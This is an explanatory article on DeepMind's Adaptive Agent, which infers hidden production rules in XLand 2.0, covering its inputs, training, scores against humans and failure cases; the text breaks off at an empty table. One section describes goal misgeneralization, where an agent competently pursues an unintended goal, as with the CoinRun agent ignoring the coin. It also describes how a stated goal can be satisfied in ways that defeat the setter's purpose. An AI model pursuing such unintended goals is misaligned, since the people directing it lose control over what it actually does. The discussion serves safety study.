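# Hidden rules and stated goals in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

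## Background: agents that adapt within an episode, and wrongly learned goals

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a neural network that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world and works out, by trial and error, rules it hasn't been told. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* and trained it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to input) to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The weights stay fixed after training, but AdA still gets better at a new task while it plays because it remembers what has happened so far.

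In a test task named Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. It contains other objects and two rules that AdA cannot see. One rule creates the cube when the right objects come together, and the other destroys objects that AdA needs, which leads to a dead end. The terrain blocks much of the view and has drops that AdA can only go down. Each attempt, from the starting state to the time limit, is a trial, and a series of trials of the same task is an episode. In its first trials, AdA tries combinations of objects and comes upon either the cube or the dead end. After each trial, the simulator resets the world, but AdA keeps its memory. Once it has found the combination that works, it collects the correct objects more efficiently in later trials. Improvement within an episode through memory alone is called in-context adaptation.

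AdA receives its goal, such as "hold a black cube", in encoded form with every observation, so only the workings of the world are unknown to it. An agent of this kind might follow its stated goal more reliably than a less adaptable one, since it can find a route to the goal even where the habits it learned in training fail. But the same ability might also give it a new way to pursue the wrong task, if what it learns from experience comes to outweigh its stated goal. Anyone who wants to direct such agents by telling them what to do needs to know which possibility is closer to the truth.

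### Policies, rewards and stated goals

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out the standard formal picture, the Markov decision process. Its main ingredients are a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$, a time limit $T$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy that makes the expected total

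$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as it can. The transition probabilities describe how the world works, and AdA's hidden rules belong there. The goal belongs to the reward function, which fixes what is worth achieving.

Often the agent's observations leave out part of the state, which makes the problem partially observable. For example, a wall may hide an object that AdA needs. A hidden rule is also an unseen part of the task, but the agent cannot discover it by changing its viewpoint. It has to act and observe what happens. In both cases, a good policy must depend on the history of observations as well as the latest one.

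A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal $g$ as an additional input, so a single network can serve many goals. During training, the reward function changes with $g$. But the network receives $g$ only as numbers, and those numbers gain meaning only to the extent that training includes situations that look alike but require different actions under different goals. If another visible cue predicted the reward equally well in every training task, a network could rely on that cue and ignore $g$ without losing any reward in training.

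### Memory as a learning algorithm

Deep reinforcement learning agents learn slowly. Duan and colleagues note that the leading Atari programs of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master a game, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed the difference to humans' prior knowledge and proposed training an agent to learn quickly. This approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, trains the agent on a distribution of tasks so that its weights encode a way of dealing with a new task.

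The construction of Duan and colleagues uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed and a signal that marks the end of a run. The internal state survives from run to run as long as the task stays the same, and a reset wipes it when a new task begins. Training maximises the reward summed over the entire series of runs. (Duan and colleagues name the series a "trial" and the single run an "episode", the reverse of DeepMind's later usage for AdA.)

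This recipe rewards exploration and inference without explicitly calling for either. The network cannot identify its task at the start. When different tasks call for different behaviour, no fixed routine scores well on all of them, so the best policy must act on what past observations and rewards imply about the current task. Using part of the first run to explore can also raise the total score, because later runs count towards it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces this line of work up to AdA, describes slow learning, in which the weights change only after several runs, and a faster process, in which the internal state changes at every step.

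Duan and colleagues tested the resulting fast learner on bandit problems, where each of several "arms" pays out with an unknown probability and the player must divide a limited number of pulls between testing arms and using the best one. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average reward of 83.5. Random choice collected 49.9, and a close approximation to the Gittins index, a method proven optimal for a version of this problem, collected 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind, collecting 438.9 against 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. The shortfall apparently came from the slow outer training rather than the network's memory, because the same architecture reached the level of the Gittins method when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method's choices.

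Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small random worlds of ten states and five actions. Over ten runs the network scored 156.2 and the best hand-designed algorithm scored 150.2, but over 100 runs the network fell behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. They suggest that the network did well over ten runs because it stopped exploring sooner. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, far too many to estimate in ten runs.

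At DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at much the same method and tested more directly where the learning takes place. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new problems. The network still learned within each problem, and did better than two standard algorithms, though worse than the Gittins method. When they removed only the input that reported the last reward, performance fell to chance. In such a system, then, reward shapes the weights during training and afterwards serves as evidence, which the memory uses to tell one task from another.

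Wang and colleagues also stress that the learned procedure is suited to the family of tasks it was trained on. In their example, the payout probabilities of two arms always sum to one, so pulling either arm gives information about both. A network trained on such pairs can exploit this link, which standard algorithms do not. This is a great advantage when experience is limited, but training would build in an accidental regularity just as readily as a useful one.

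### From XLand 1.0 to XLand 2.0

AdA needed many varied tasks, and DeepMind had already started building a source of them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated space in which a program generates worlds by fitting terrain tiles together on a grid and placing movable objects and players among them. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow.

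A goal in XLand is a condition on the state of the world that is either true or false at any moment. Designers build goals from simple relations, such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", and their negations, which they can join with "and" and "or". Hide and seek takes one relation per player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker. A player earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which its goal holds and 0 for every other. Each player observes its own goal but not its reward, so it has to recognise for itself when it has succeeded.

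These first agents had to handle new tasks without practising them, an ability called zero-shot generalisation. Stooke and colleagues report that their agent scored some reward on every held-out evaluation task that a human could solve, and that it played Capture the Flag reasonably well after training on 700,000 games that did not include it. "Some reward" is a modest standard, since an agent can meet it by holding the goal condition briefly. Layouts, goals and opponents varied between tasks, but objects always behaved the same way. For example, placing a sphere next to a cube never changed either object.

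XLand 2.0, which the Adaptive Agents Team built for AdA, changed that. It added production rules, each consisting of a condition and a list of objects. When the condition is met, for example when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, the objects in the condition vanish and the listed ones appear. Some or all of a task's rules may be hidden from the agent. With these rules, there are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Goals became simpler, with a single relation or its negation replacing the longer formulas of 2021. DeepMind also let the agent repeat a task over several trials with its memory intact, and gave it the reward from the previous step as input. AdA therefore has the evidence that Wang's network depended on, as well as a stated goal.

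### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent in a new situation can fail because it does not know what to do, or it can skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization when the reward during training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

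Their best-known case is CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with the coin at the far right, beside a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

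To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases and carried on through every time. The coin did have some effect, because the trained agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that ignored the coin and only ran into it by accident. Training on 100,000 different levels had not prevented the failure, because the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in this game.

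In a capability failure, the CoinRun agent would have died on the way or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing two explanations of a stretch of behaviour $\tau$. Either $\tau$ comes from an agent that is optimising some reward function, not necessarily the intended one, or it comes from a "device", a fixed mapping from observations to actions with no aim. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. They tested the definition on constructed behaviour in a small grid world. For paths that led reliably to the old goal position, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the behaviour came from an agent. For paths that wandered at random, as after a capability failure, the probability was 0.067. The calculation soon becomes intractable in richer environments,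 so in practice researchers diagnose goal misgeneralization with experiments like the one with the wall.

Both failures differ from those caused by a badly chosen reward. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct reward function, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward function scores highly on it.

Unlike AdA, the CoinRun agent had no memory and no goal input. Without memory, it could not learn from one attempt to the next that running right no longer led to reward. The coin was on the screen, but nothing in the agent's input identified it as the goal.

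Some proposals for advanced AI depend on the system following an instruction of that kind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues against treating every highly capable system as a rational agent with its own goals, and instead describes AI systems as performing tasks and so providing services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises each service as delivering a bounded result for a specific task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Whoever assigns the task supplies the goal, which works only if the assignment governs the system's behaviour. If a system accepts an assignment but then does whatever was rewarded during training, it has, for practical purposes, its own goals.

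Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that predicts how much reward the outcomes will bring. Improving the first model should make incompetent failures rarer. But if the second is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This is an intuition about agents with two separate models, and AdA may not divide so cleanly. Still, when AdA discovers hidden production rules, it gets better at predicting what its actions will lead to. Whether this serves the stated goal depends on how far the goal input, rather than some regularity left over from training, determines which outcomes AdA pursues.

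## What the Adaptive Agent is told and what it must discover

AdA receives an observation 7.5 times a second. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second and passes every fourth frame to the agent, so a trial of 10 to 40 seconds comes to between 75 and 300 steps. An appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists what an observation contains. Apart from a few entries that never change or that repeat others, the parts are these:

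| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 72 × 96 pixels, in colour | The view from the agent's own position |
| Hand | 3 numbers | Whether the agent holds an object, how far away the object is, and the force on it |
| Goal | 6 numbers | Negated or not, the relation, and the shape and colour of each of two objects |
| Production rules | Up to 16 rules, 26 numbers each | The condition and the products of each rule, with special codes for hidden parts |
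| Last action | 10 numbers | The agent's previous action |
| Last reward | 1 number | The reward from the previous step |
| Trials and time | 10 numbers | Trials remaining, time left in this trial, time until the last trial, and trial lengths |

AdA relies on its camera image alone to locate things. It gets no map or list of the objects present, so it has to look for them and remember where it saw them. The human players DeepMind compared with AdA had the same view at a higher resolution. Before each trial, they could read the goal and any visible rules for as long as they liked, so they, like AdA, knew what they were trying to achieve.

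Unlike the 2021 agents, AdA receives its most recent reward as an input, so it can tell that it has succeeded even when it cannot see the objects involved, for example after two spheres have rolled together behind a wall.

The goal entry describes the goal directly. For "a purple sphere is near a yellow cube", the six numbers stand for: not negated, near, sphere, purple, cube, yellow. A task's designer can hide production rules from AdA, wholly or in part, but no mask ever covers the goal. AdA never has to find out what it is meant to achieve, only how the world works. In symbols, its observation at step $t$ is

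$$o_t = \big(x_t,\; g,\; M(\rho),\; a_{t-1},\; r_{t-1},\; c_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ stands for the image and the hand readings, $g$ for the goal, $\rho$ for the production rules, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ for the last action and reward, and $c_t$ for the information about trials and time. The mask $M$ acts on $\rho$ and on nothing else.

A small module in the network turns the goal into eight numbers, while the rules and the image get 256 each. Another module then merges all the inputs and passes the result to the memory. Eight numbers are more than enough to distinguish a thousand goals, and training can give them any weight, so the goal's small encoding does not make it unimportant.

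### Three ways to hide a rule

A production rule replaces the objects in its condition with others, its products. The encoding has room for three conditions and four products per rule, though every task in the AdA experiments uses a single condition. The Adaptive Agents Team hides rules in three ways. Here is how each would change what AdA receives about one rule:

| Mask | What AdA receives |
|---|---|
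| None | near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube |
| Whole rule | (hidden rule) |
| Object | near(hidden object 1, black cube) → purple cube |
| Predicate | hidden relation 1(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube |

Masking a whole rule hides its condition and products, but AdA can still tell that a rule exists. An object mask replaces one kind of object with the same number in every rule, so AdA can tell when two rules involve the same unknown object. A predicate mask leaves the objects visible but hides the relation between them, so AdA may have to find out whether they must touch or only be close together.

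An object mask hides an object in the rules but not in the goal. If AdA has to hold a black cube and the mask covers black cubes, AdA still receives "black cube" as part of its goal, but it cannot tell from the rules which rule creates one. Masks leave marked gaps, never false information, and AdA can fill the gaps by acting and watching the result.

### How the generator builds a task

To make a single-player task, DeepMind's task generator first sets the goal by drawing a relation, possibly negated, and two objects at random. It then adds a chain of one to four production rules, which the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. The world starts with the objects that the first rule needs, plus up to ten distractors, which are not used in the chain or the goal.

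Suppose the goal is to hold a black cube and the chain has two steps. The generator might produce these rules (the example is made up, but follows the published procedure):

1. near(black pyramid, purple cube) → yellow sphere, purple pyramid
2. touching(yellow sphere, purple pyramid) → black cube

The world would then start with a black pyramid, a purple cube and some distractors. The player has to bring the pyramid and the purple cube together, and then do the same with the two objects that appear.

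Next the generator adds dead-end rules. Their conditions can involve distractors or objects that the player needs, but they produce only distractors. In the example, a dead-end rule might turn a yellow sphere into a yellow pyramid when it touches a black sphere. A player who triggers this rule after the first step loses the yellow sphere and may be unable to finish the task in that trial. The Adaptive Agents Team included such rules to discourage agents from triggering every rule they can. Without dead ends, an agent could do well by pushing everything together and would have little reason to work out what each rule does.

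Finally, the generator randomly chooses which parts of the rules to hide and how to hide them. It combines the goal and rules with a world whose terrain comes from the 2021 procedure. Because the useful chain always leads to the objects in the goal, an agent might learn to follow the chain without consulting the goal, at least when it can see the rules.

For two-player tasks, the generator starts with a single-player task and replaces some references to the first player with references to the second. Both players receive the same goal, but each has a separate mask, so one may see rules that the other doesn't. In a probe task called Information Asymmetry, for example, the first player sees all the rules and the second sees none, which gives the second a reason to watch and imitate the first.

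Most of the probe tasks, which people wrote by hand, hide all the rules, but some reveal more. "Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut" shows the player a complete route to the goal and hides one rule that makes a faster route possible. The player can succeed without discovering the hidden rule, but does better by finding it. Several navigation tasks have no production rules, and the player only has to find an object or remember where it was.

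### What a player can learn in Wrong Pair Disappears

At the first step of Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal entry stands for "the player holds a black cube". The rules entry shows only that there are two rules. The last reward is zero. AdA starts each trial facing a random direction, which determines what part of the terrain the camera shows. The rest of the starting state stays the same from trial to trial, so AdA can reuse what it learns about the layout as well as the rules.

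An easier variant of the task reveals more of its structure. It hides only the objects that go into each rule, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* writes out what the player receives:

$$\text{touch}(?_1, ?_2) \rightarrow \text{black cube}$$

$$\text{touch}(?_3, ?_2) \rightarrow \text{(nothing)}$$

A player can tell at once from this that one rule is useful, that the other is a dead end, and that both use the same object, $?_2$. The player therefore needs $?_2$ but could lose it. In the original version, the player has to discover all of this, including that contact triggers the rules.

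The obvious way to test a pair of objects is to carry one to the other until they touch. This normally tests for both contact and nearness, since "near" means at most one metre apart. If nothing happens, the pair is probably irrelevant. If both objects vanish and a black cube appears, the player has found the useful rule. If they vanish and leave nothing, the player has found the dead-end rule and cannot make the cube in that trial unless there are spare copies.

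The dead end still gives the player information. Suppose a black sphere and a yellow pyramid vanish in the easier variant. One of them must be $?_2$, so in the next trial, when both are back, the player should try each of them with the remaining objects. AdA needs to learn only as much about the rules as its goal requires, so a player who succeeds may never learn the exact rule. If two objects vanish as they approach each other, the player can't tell whether nearness or contact was the trigger, but bringing the same two together will work again either way.

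The Adaptive Agents Team illustrates a run of three 20-second trials. AdA ended the first trial in the dead end with a score of 0. It found the solution in the second and scored 13, then took a more efficient route in the third and scored 16. When the cube appeared in the second trial, that was evidence about the rule before any reward arrived, because AdA earns its reward only once it picks the cube up.

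Four other probe tasks isolate the effect of hidden rules more sharply. As the project website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains, these "Same Signature" tasks look exactly alike to AdA at the first step. They have the same world, objects and goal, and each has three fully hidden rules. But they require different behaviour:

- In Match Colours, the player has to bring two objects of the same colour close together, which triggers the only rule it needs.
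- In Three Steps, it has to trigger all three rules.
- In Two Dead Ends, only one rule helps, and the other two make the task unsolvable.
- In Destroy to Protect, the player must first get rid of a black sphere by going near it, and only then create the yellow cube that it needs. Otherwise, both are destroyed as soon as there is a clear line between them.

All four tasks have the same goal, and no policy can identify the task from the first observation. The player has to act to find out which task it is in.

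### A thousand goals and $10^{40}$ tasks

XLand 2.0 is vast, but it contains surprisingly few goals. Four shapes and three colours make 12 kinds of object. The relations are "touching", "near", "hold" and "see", together with their negations, and the Adaptive Agents Team counts seven predicates in its own estimate of the number of tasks. With two objects per goal, this gives

$$7 \times 12 \times 12 = 1{,}008$$

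possible goals. The team does not publish this figure. It is a rough calculation from the published lists, and it treats "a cube near a sphere" and "a sphere near a cube" as different goals. Merging such duplicates, and allowing for goals that involve the player, leaves about half as many.

The estimate of at least $10^{40}$ tasks assumes at most five production rules with up to three products each, seven masking options and up to 20 objects in the world. By a calculation that is again not the team's own, the rules account for about 29 of the 40 orders of magnitude and the goal for only three. With 1,008 possible conditions and $12^3 = 1{,}728$ ways to fill three product slots, there are about 1.7 million possible rules, and five of them can be combined in roughly $10^{29}$ ways if their order does not matter. Identifying one goal among 1,008 would take about ten yes-or-no questions, compared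 with about 133 for one task among $10^{40}$.

The estimate covers only goals and rules, and terrain adds more variety. For worlds of nine by nine tiles, Stooke and colleagues put the number of distinct layouts above $10^{16}$.

XLand 1.0 had longer goal formulas than XLand 2.0. Stooke and colleagues calculated that there were more than $10^{18}$ possible goals with three alternatives of three conditions each, drawn from about 200 elementary relations. The Adaptive Agents Team dropped compound goals because production rules can achieve much the same effect, by making a player satisfy several conditions in sequence or by giving it several routes to the same result. A new task in XLand 1.0 could easily have a goal that the agent had never met, whereas the novelty in XLand 2.0 is mostly in the rules and the terrain.

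AdA's test results show how well it pursues familiar goals under unfamiliar rules, but not how it would respond to a new goal. To keep test tasks out of training, the Adaptive Agents Team replaced any test task whose combination of goal and production rules already occurred in the training set. But the largest pool of single-player training tasks contained 500,000 such combinations, and the generator drew goals uniformly, so each goal would have appeared in about 500 of them. Almost every test goal must therefore have been available during training, alongside other rules.

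### Hidden dynamics, hidden goals and misstated intentions

AdA has to work out only the hidden dynamics of a task. It is told which outcome counts as success, but not everything its actions will lead to. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar puzzle, the Game Of Hidden Rules, in which an agent has to clear a 6 × 6 board by placing pieces into buckets according to rules that it must infer. The aim is always to clear the board, so the agent needs no separate goal input. AdA does need one, because the aim in XLand changes from task to task.

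If a designer hid the goal in Wrong Pair Disappears by blanking out its six numbers, AdA could still learn the production rules by watching objects vanish and appear. But it wouldn't learn that it should hold the black cube until it happened to pick one up and received a reward. The bandit problems of Duan and Wang were closer to this, because the players could learn which arm was worth pulling only from the payouts.

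The stated goal can also differ from what the person who set it wanted. In the probe task Antimatter, the goal is that no black sphere has a clear line to a yellow sphere. A player can achieve this by moving the spheres, by blocking the line, or by making the spheres touch, since a production rule destroys any black and yellow sphere that touch. If the person who set the task also wanted the spheres to stay intact, destroying them would earn full reward but defeat the purpose. AdA could learn every rule and still not discover the mistake, because neither the rules nor the rewards show that the person wanted the spheres intact.

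With hidden dynamics, the agent receives the goal $g$ but only a masked description of the dynamics, $M(\rho)$. With a hidden goal, the mask hides $g$, either alone or along with parts of $\rho$. With a misstated intention, the agent receives $g$ in full, but $g$ differs from $g^*$, the outcome the person wants. Exploration can solve the first problem, and it can solve the second if rewards or other evidence point to the goal. It can solve the third only if the agent has evidence about $g^*$ beyond the stated goal and the reward.

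In XLand, AdA is told its goal, and the reward is consistent with that goal. If AdA still skilfully pursued a different outcome, that would be goal misgeneralization.

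## How the agent was trained and how well it adapts

AdA's weights stop changing before testing, so its ability to adapt has to come from training. DeepMind trained the single-player version, a network with 353 million weights, for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, this took about five weeks on 64 TPUv3 devices, Google's chips for machine learning. DeepMind spent the first week training a smaller network to serve as AdA's teacher, and the other four training AdA itself. If each step stands for one observation, AdA practised for the equivalent of more than 400 years. Its performance had not levelled off by the end of training.

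### Learning over several trials

Each training episode consists of one to six trials, and AdA's input includes the number remaining. As in the 2016 experiments, training counts rewards from all the trials in an episode, which encourages AdA to explore early.

Later rewards count for less, however, because the discount factor is 0.99. If it applies at every observation, a reward one 20-second trial ahead keeps $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%, of its weight. With a 40-second trial, it keeps about 5%. AdA therefore had little incentive to give up reward in one trial for information that would help in the next. Its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. An agent that explored more when it had more trials ahead should have scored lower in the first trial of the longer episodes. DeepMind's team suggests that AdA's behaviour may be the best policy for these tasks,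 or that the discount may have made it short-sighted.

The learning algorithm, called Muesli, trains the network to make predictions as well as to choose actions. At each step $t$, a small recurrent network takes the output of AdA's memory and predicts three things for the current step and the next four: the reward $\hat r$, the value $\hat v$ (the discounted total of the rewards still to come), and the probabilities $\hat\pi$ of AdA's possible actions. Each has its own loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

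$$\mathcal{L}_r^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat r_i^{\,t} - r_{t+i}\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_v^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat v_i^{\,t} - G_{t+i}\right)^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{CMPO}}^{t+i} \,\|\, \hat\pi_i^{\,t}\right).$$

The first loss compares the predicted rewards with the rewards AdA received. The second compares the predicted values with $G$, an estimate that combines recorded rewards with the network's own predictions. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The target for this third loss, $\pi_{\text{CMPO}}$, is a version of AdA's current policy that gives more probability to actions that seem better than average, with limits on how far it can shift. Another loss improves the immediate choice of action.

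These losses require AdA to predict rewards, values and its own actions. None of them refers to hidden rules, and AdA doesn't have to predict which objects a rule will create or what the camera will show. But remembering what has happened can make its predictions more accurate. After hitting a dead end, for example, AdA should expect no reward for the rest of the trial, and in the next trial it can earn reward if it remembers to keep the same objects apart. Training therefore favours weights that make the network remember such events and use them.

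### A memory that can look up earlier steps

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that stores a representation of each step. At every new step, it compares the present with these representations and draws most heavily on the relevant ones, an operation called attention. The plain recurrent networks in the 2016 experiments had to compress the entire past into one internal state, which they overwrote at every step.

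AdA's Transformer has six layers, each of which can attend to the previous 300 steps. The stored representations of those steps already contain information from earlier ones, so the agent can in principle use information from up to $6 \times 300 = 1{,}800$ steps back, which is four minutes of play, or six trials of the maximum length.

### Choosing what to practise

Most tasks drawn at random from the pool are too hard or too easy for AdA to learn much from. The Adaptive Agents Team tried two ways of selecting more useful ones.

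The first method, no-op filtering, compares AdA with a policy that does nothing. Each plays a candidate task ten times, one trial each time. The task enters training if the idle policy does not score too well, AdA does well in at most half of its attempts, and AdA's scores differ enough from the idle policy's and from one another. The team used this method for most of its comparisons between versions of AdA.

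For the main agent, it used prioritised level replay (PLR), which keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and returns to them for as long as they seem useful. PLR tries to find tasks on which AdA has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible policy would. Since nobody knows the best possible reward for a new task, the team used AdA's prediction errors instead. At one step AdA predicts the value of its situation. One step later it has received a reward and made a new prediction, and the mismatch between the two is the error. For an episode of $k$ trials, PLR scores the task by the average error in the last trial:

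$$f_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\left(\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\left|\,r_i + \gamma \hat v_{i+1} - \hat v_i\,\right| \;-\; \mu_k\right).$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of steps in the trial, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the running mean and standard deviation of this error for that trial number, over all the tasks tried. Without this correction, PLR would favour episodes with few trials, because their last trials tend to have larger errors.

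Prediction errors in early trials do not count toward a task's score, because AdA is still exploring then and large errors are expected. A large error in the last trial more likely means that AdA has not mastered the task. At each draw, PLR takes a task from the archive with probability 0.2 and trains AdA on it for 30 trials. Otherwise it tests a new random task, which enters the archive if its score is higher than the lowest one there.

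Prediction error is an imperfect substitute for regret. The team notes that it tends to rise as AdA earns more reward, and it can be high when the outcome depends on luck, however well AdA plays. Mathematical results about training on true regret may therefore not apply to AdA. In practice, both PLR and no-op filtering selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones later, such as those with more rules, although neither method measures complexity.

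### Learning from a smaller teacher

For its first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a teacher, a process called distillation. The teacher was a network of 76 million weights that DeepMind had trained from scratch with the same method for 25 billion steps. AdA controlled the player, while the teacher received the same observations and output its own probability for each action. An extra loss pushed AdA's predicted actions towards the teacher's. AdA then continued without the teacher. Distillation let AdA skip much of a slow early phase. The team suspects that networks trained from scratch also form poor internal representations early on, which hold them back later.

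### Results on new tasks

The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training generator and on the 30 single-player probe tasks. In separate episodes, AdA had 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials, and only the last trial counted towards the score. AdA may use early trials to explore, so the last one better reflects what it has learned. In training, AdA never had as many as 8 trials in an episode.

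Some tasks offer much more reward than others, so the team divided AdA's last-trial reward by an estimate of the most it could earn in one trial. To get this estimate, they further trained an earlier version of AdA on the test tasks until it stopped improving, then recorded its best result on each. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as this specially trained version. AdA may still have played imperfectly, and scores can exceed 1.

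In its first trial, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the test tasks and scored above 0.8 on 40% of them. With 13 trials, it scored above 0.8 on 72%. The 20th percentile score, which four-fifths of the tasks reach or exceed, rose even more, from 0.04 to 0.61. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA improved on over 80% of the test tasks, with especially large gains between one trial and two. In the first trial, AdA did as well as an otherwise identical agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its first-trial performance.

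Earlier work gave little reason to expect this result. A similar kind of agent with a small Transformer had done only marginally better than a random heuristic on Alchemy, a 2021 benchmark with chemistry-like rules. Alchemy inspired XLand's production rules.

AdA can also remember where the objects are, so some of the improvement may not come from learning the rules. High scores also don't prove that AdA used its goal input, since it may simply have followed the chain of useful rules.

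The single episode of Wrong Pair Disappears described earlier is weak evidence by itself, because AdA's scores on one task vary widely from run to run. The team therefore averaged its probe-task results over 50 runs for each number of trials. The average score on Wrong Pair Disappears also rose with more trials, and with eight it came close to that of the specialist version of AdA. The average rose because AdA solved the task both more often and faster.

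AdA stopped improving after 13 trials. To see whether this limit was fundamental, the team trained smaller agents on episodes of up to 24 trials and gave them four times as much effective memory. These agents kept improving for longer, in episodes of more than 30 minutes. A larger memory helped only when the training episodes were longer too.

A separate two-player agent with 533 million weights improved on almost 90% of its held-out tasks. Its training partners included earlier copies of itself. In one probe task, two players on opposite sides of a wall must pass objects across it in a particular order, and the agents learned within an episode to divide the work. On the test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random.

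### What "human timescale" means

DeepMind recruited 100 people to play the 30 single-player probe tasks. They first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the basics of XLand. Since people remember a task after playing it, each person played each task only once, in an episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials. Everyone received the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart. Technical problems cut short 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 players for each combination of task and number of trials.

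Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. The team first compared their ordinary scores, which divide each player's reward by that of the specialist AdA. It then rescaled each group's median scores to run from that group's lowest to its highest. On this second measure, AdA's curve lies above the human one, so AdA reached a given share of its total improvement in at least as few trials as people did.

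The rescaling was meant to allow for systematic differences between the two groups. People played over a network connection, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. But rescaling also removes any real difference in skill. A player who improves from poor to mediocre in two trials can have the same rescaled curve as one who improves from good to excellent. Lag might also have slowed people's improvement, and rescaling would not correct for that.

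"Human timescale" therefore refers to how many trials AdA needs to improve on a new task once it knows XLand, not to the time it takes to learn XLand. Even the longest test episode, 13 trials of 40 seconds, takes less than nine minutes. AdA needed centuries of simulated play to learn XLand, while people managed with 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience with objects and space.

DeepMind also used scores on the probe tasks to choose the training settings for its best agent, though it never trained AdA's weights on those tasks. AdA may therefore do somewhat better on these 30 tasks than it would on an equally varied new set. The 1,000 generated tasks do not seem to have this problem, but the team has no human scores for them.

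### Tasks that AdA cannot solve

People could solve a few probe tasks that AdA could not. One is Spacer Tool, in which the player has to bring two objects close together, but either object disappears if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to pick up a third object and push with it. The Adaptive Agents Team says AdA failed because situations that require using one object to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

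AdA's failure at Spacer Tool looks like a lack of capability. The specialist agent also failed, even though its further training included the task, and AdA still failed after a person demonstrated the solution. If AdA had been able to reach the goal but pursued something else, further training that rewarded the right outcome should have had a good chance of changing its behaviour. More likely, neither agent found the solution often enough to learn from it.

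The same pattern appeared in Transform to Transport, where the player has to turn a fragile object into one that is safe to carry, move it, and then change it back. The specialist agent failed there too. The scoring uses the specialist's reward as its estimate of the highest possible reward, so that estimate is far too low on tasks where the specialist fails.

When all the rules were visible, AdA could solve a difficult task called Small Workstation that people could not. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau, where one clumsy push can send an object over the edge. People probably failed because the task demands such precise control. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain AdA's weaknesses. AdA can fail at a task that a person finds manageable if the task calls for an unfamiliar kind of solution.

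AdA also failed at a long navigation task in which the target is visible at the start but disappears from view along the way. Its failure at another navigation task, finding a yellow cube, may instead come from a preference it acquired in training. The project website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* shows more tasks that the team selected because AdA could not solve them or barely improved at them.

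### Which parts of the training matter

To find out what each part of the method contributes, the team trained versions of AdA with one part changed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
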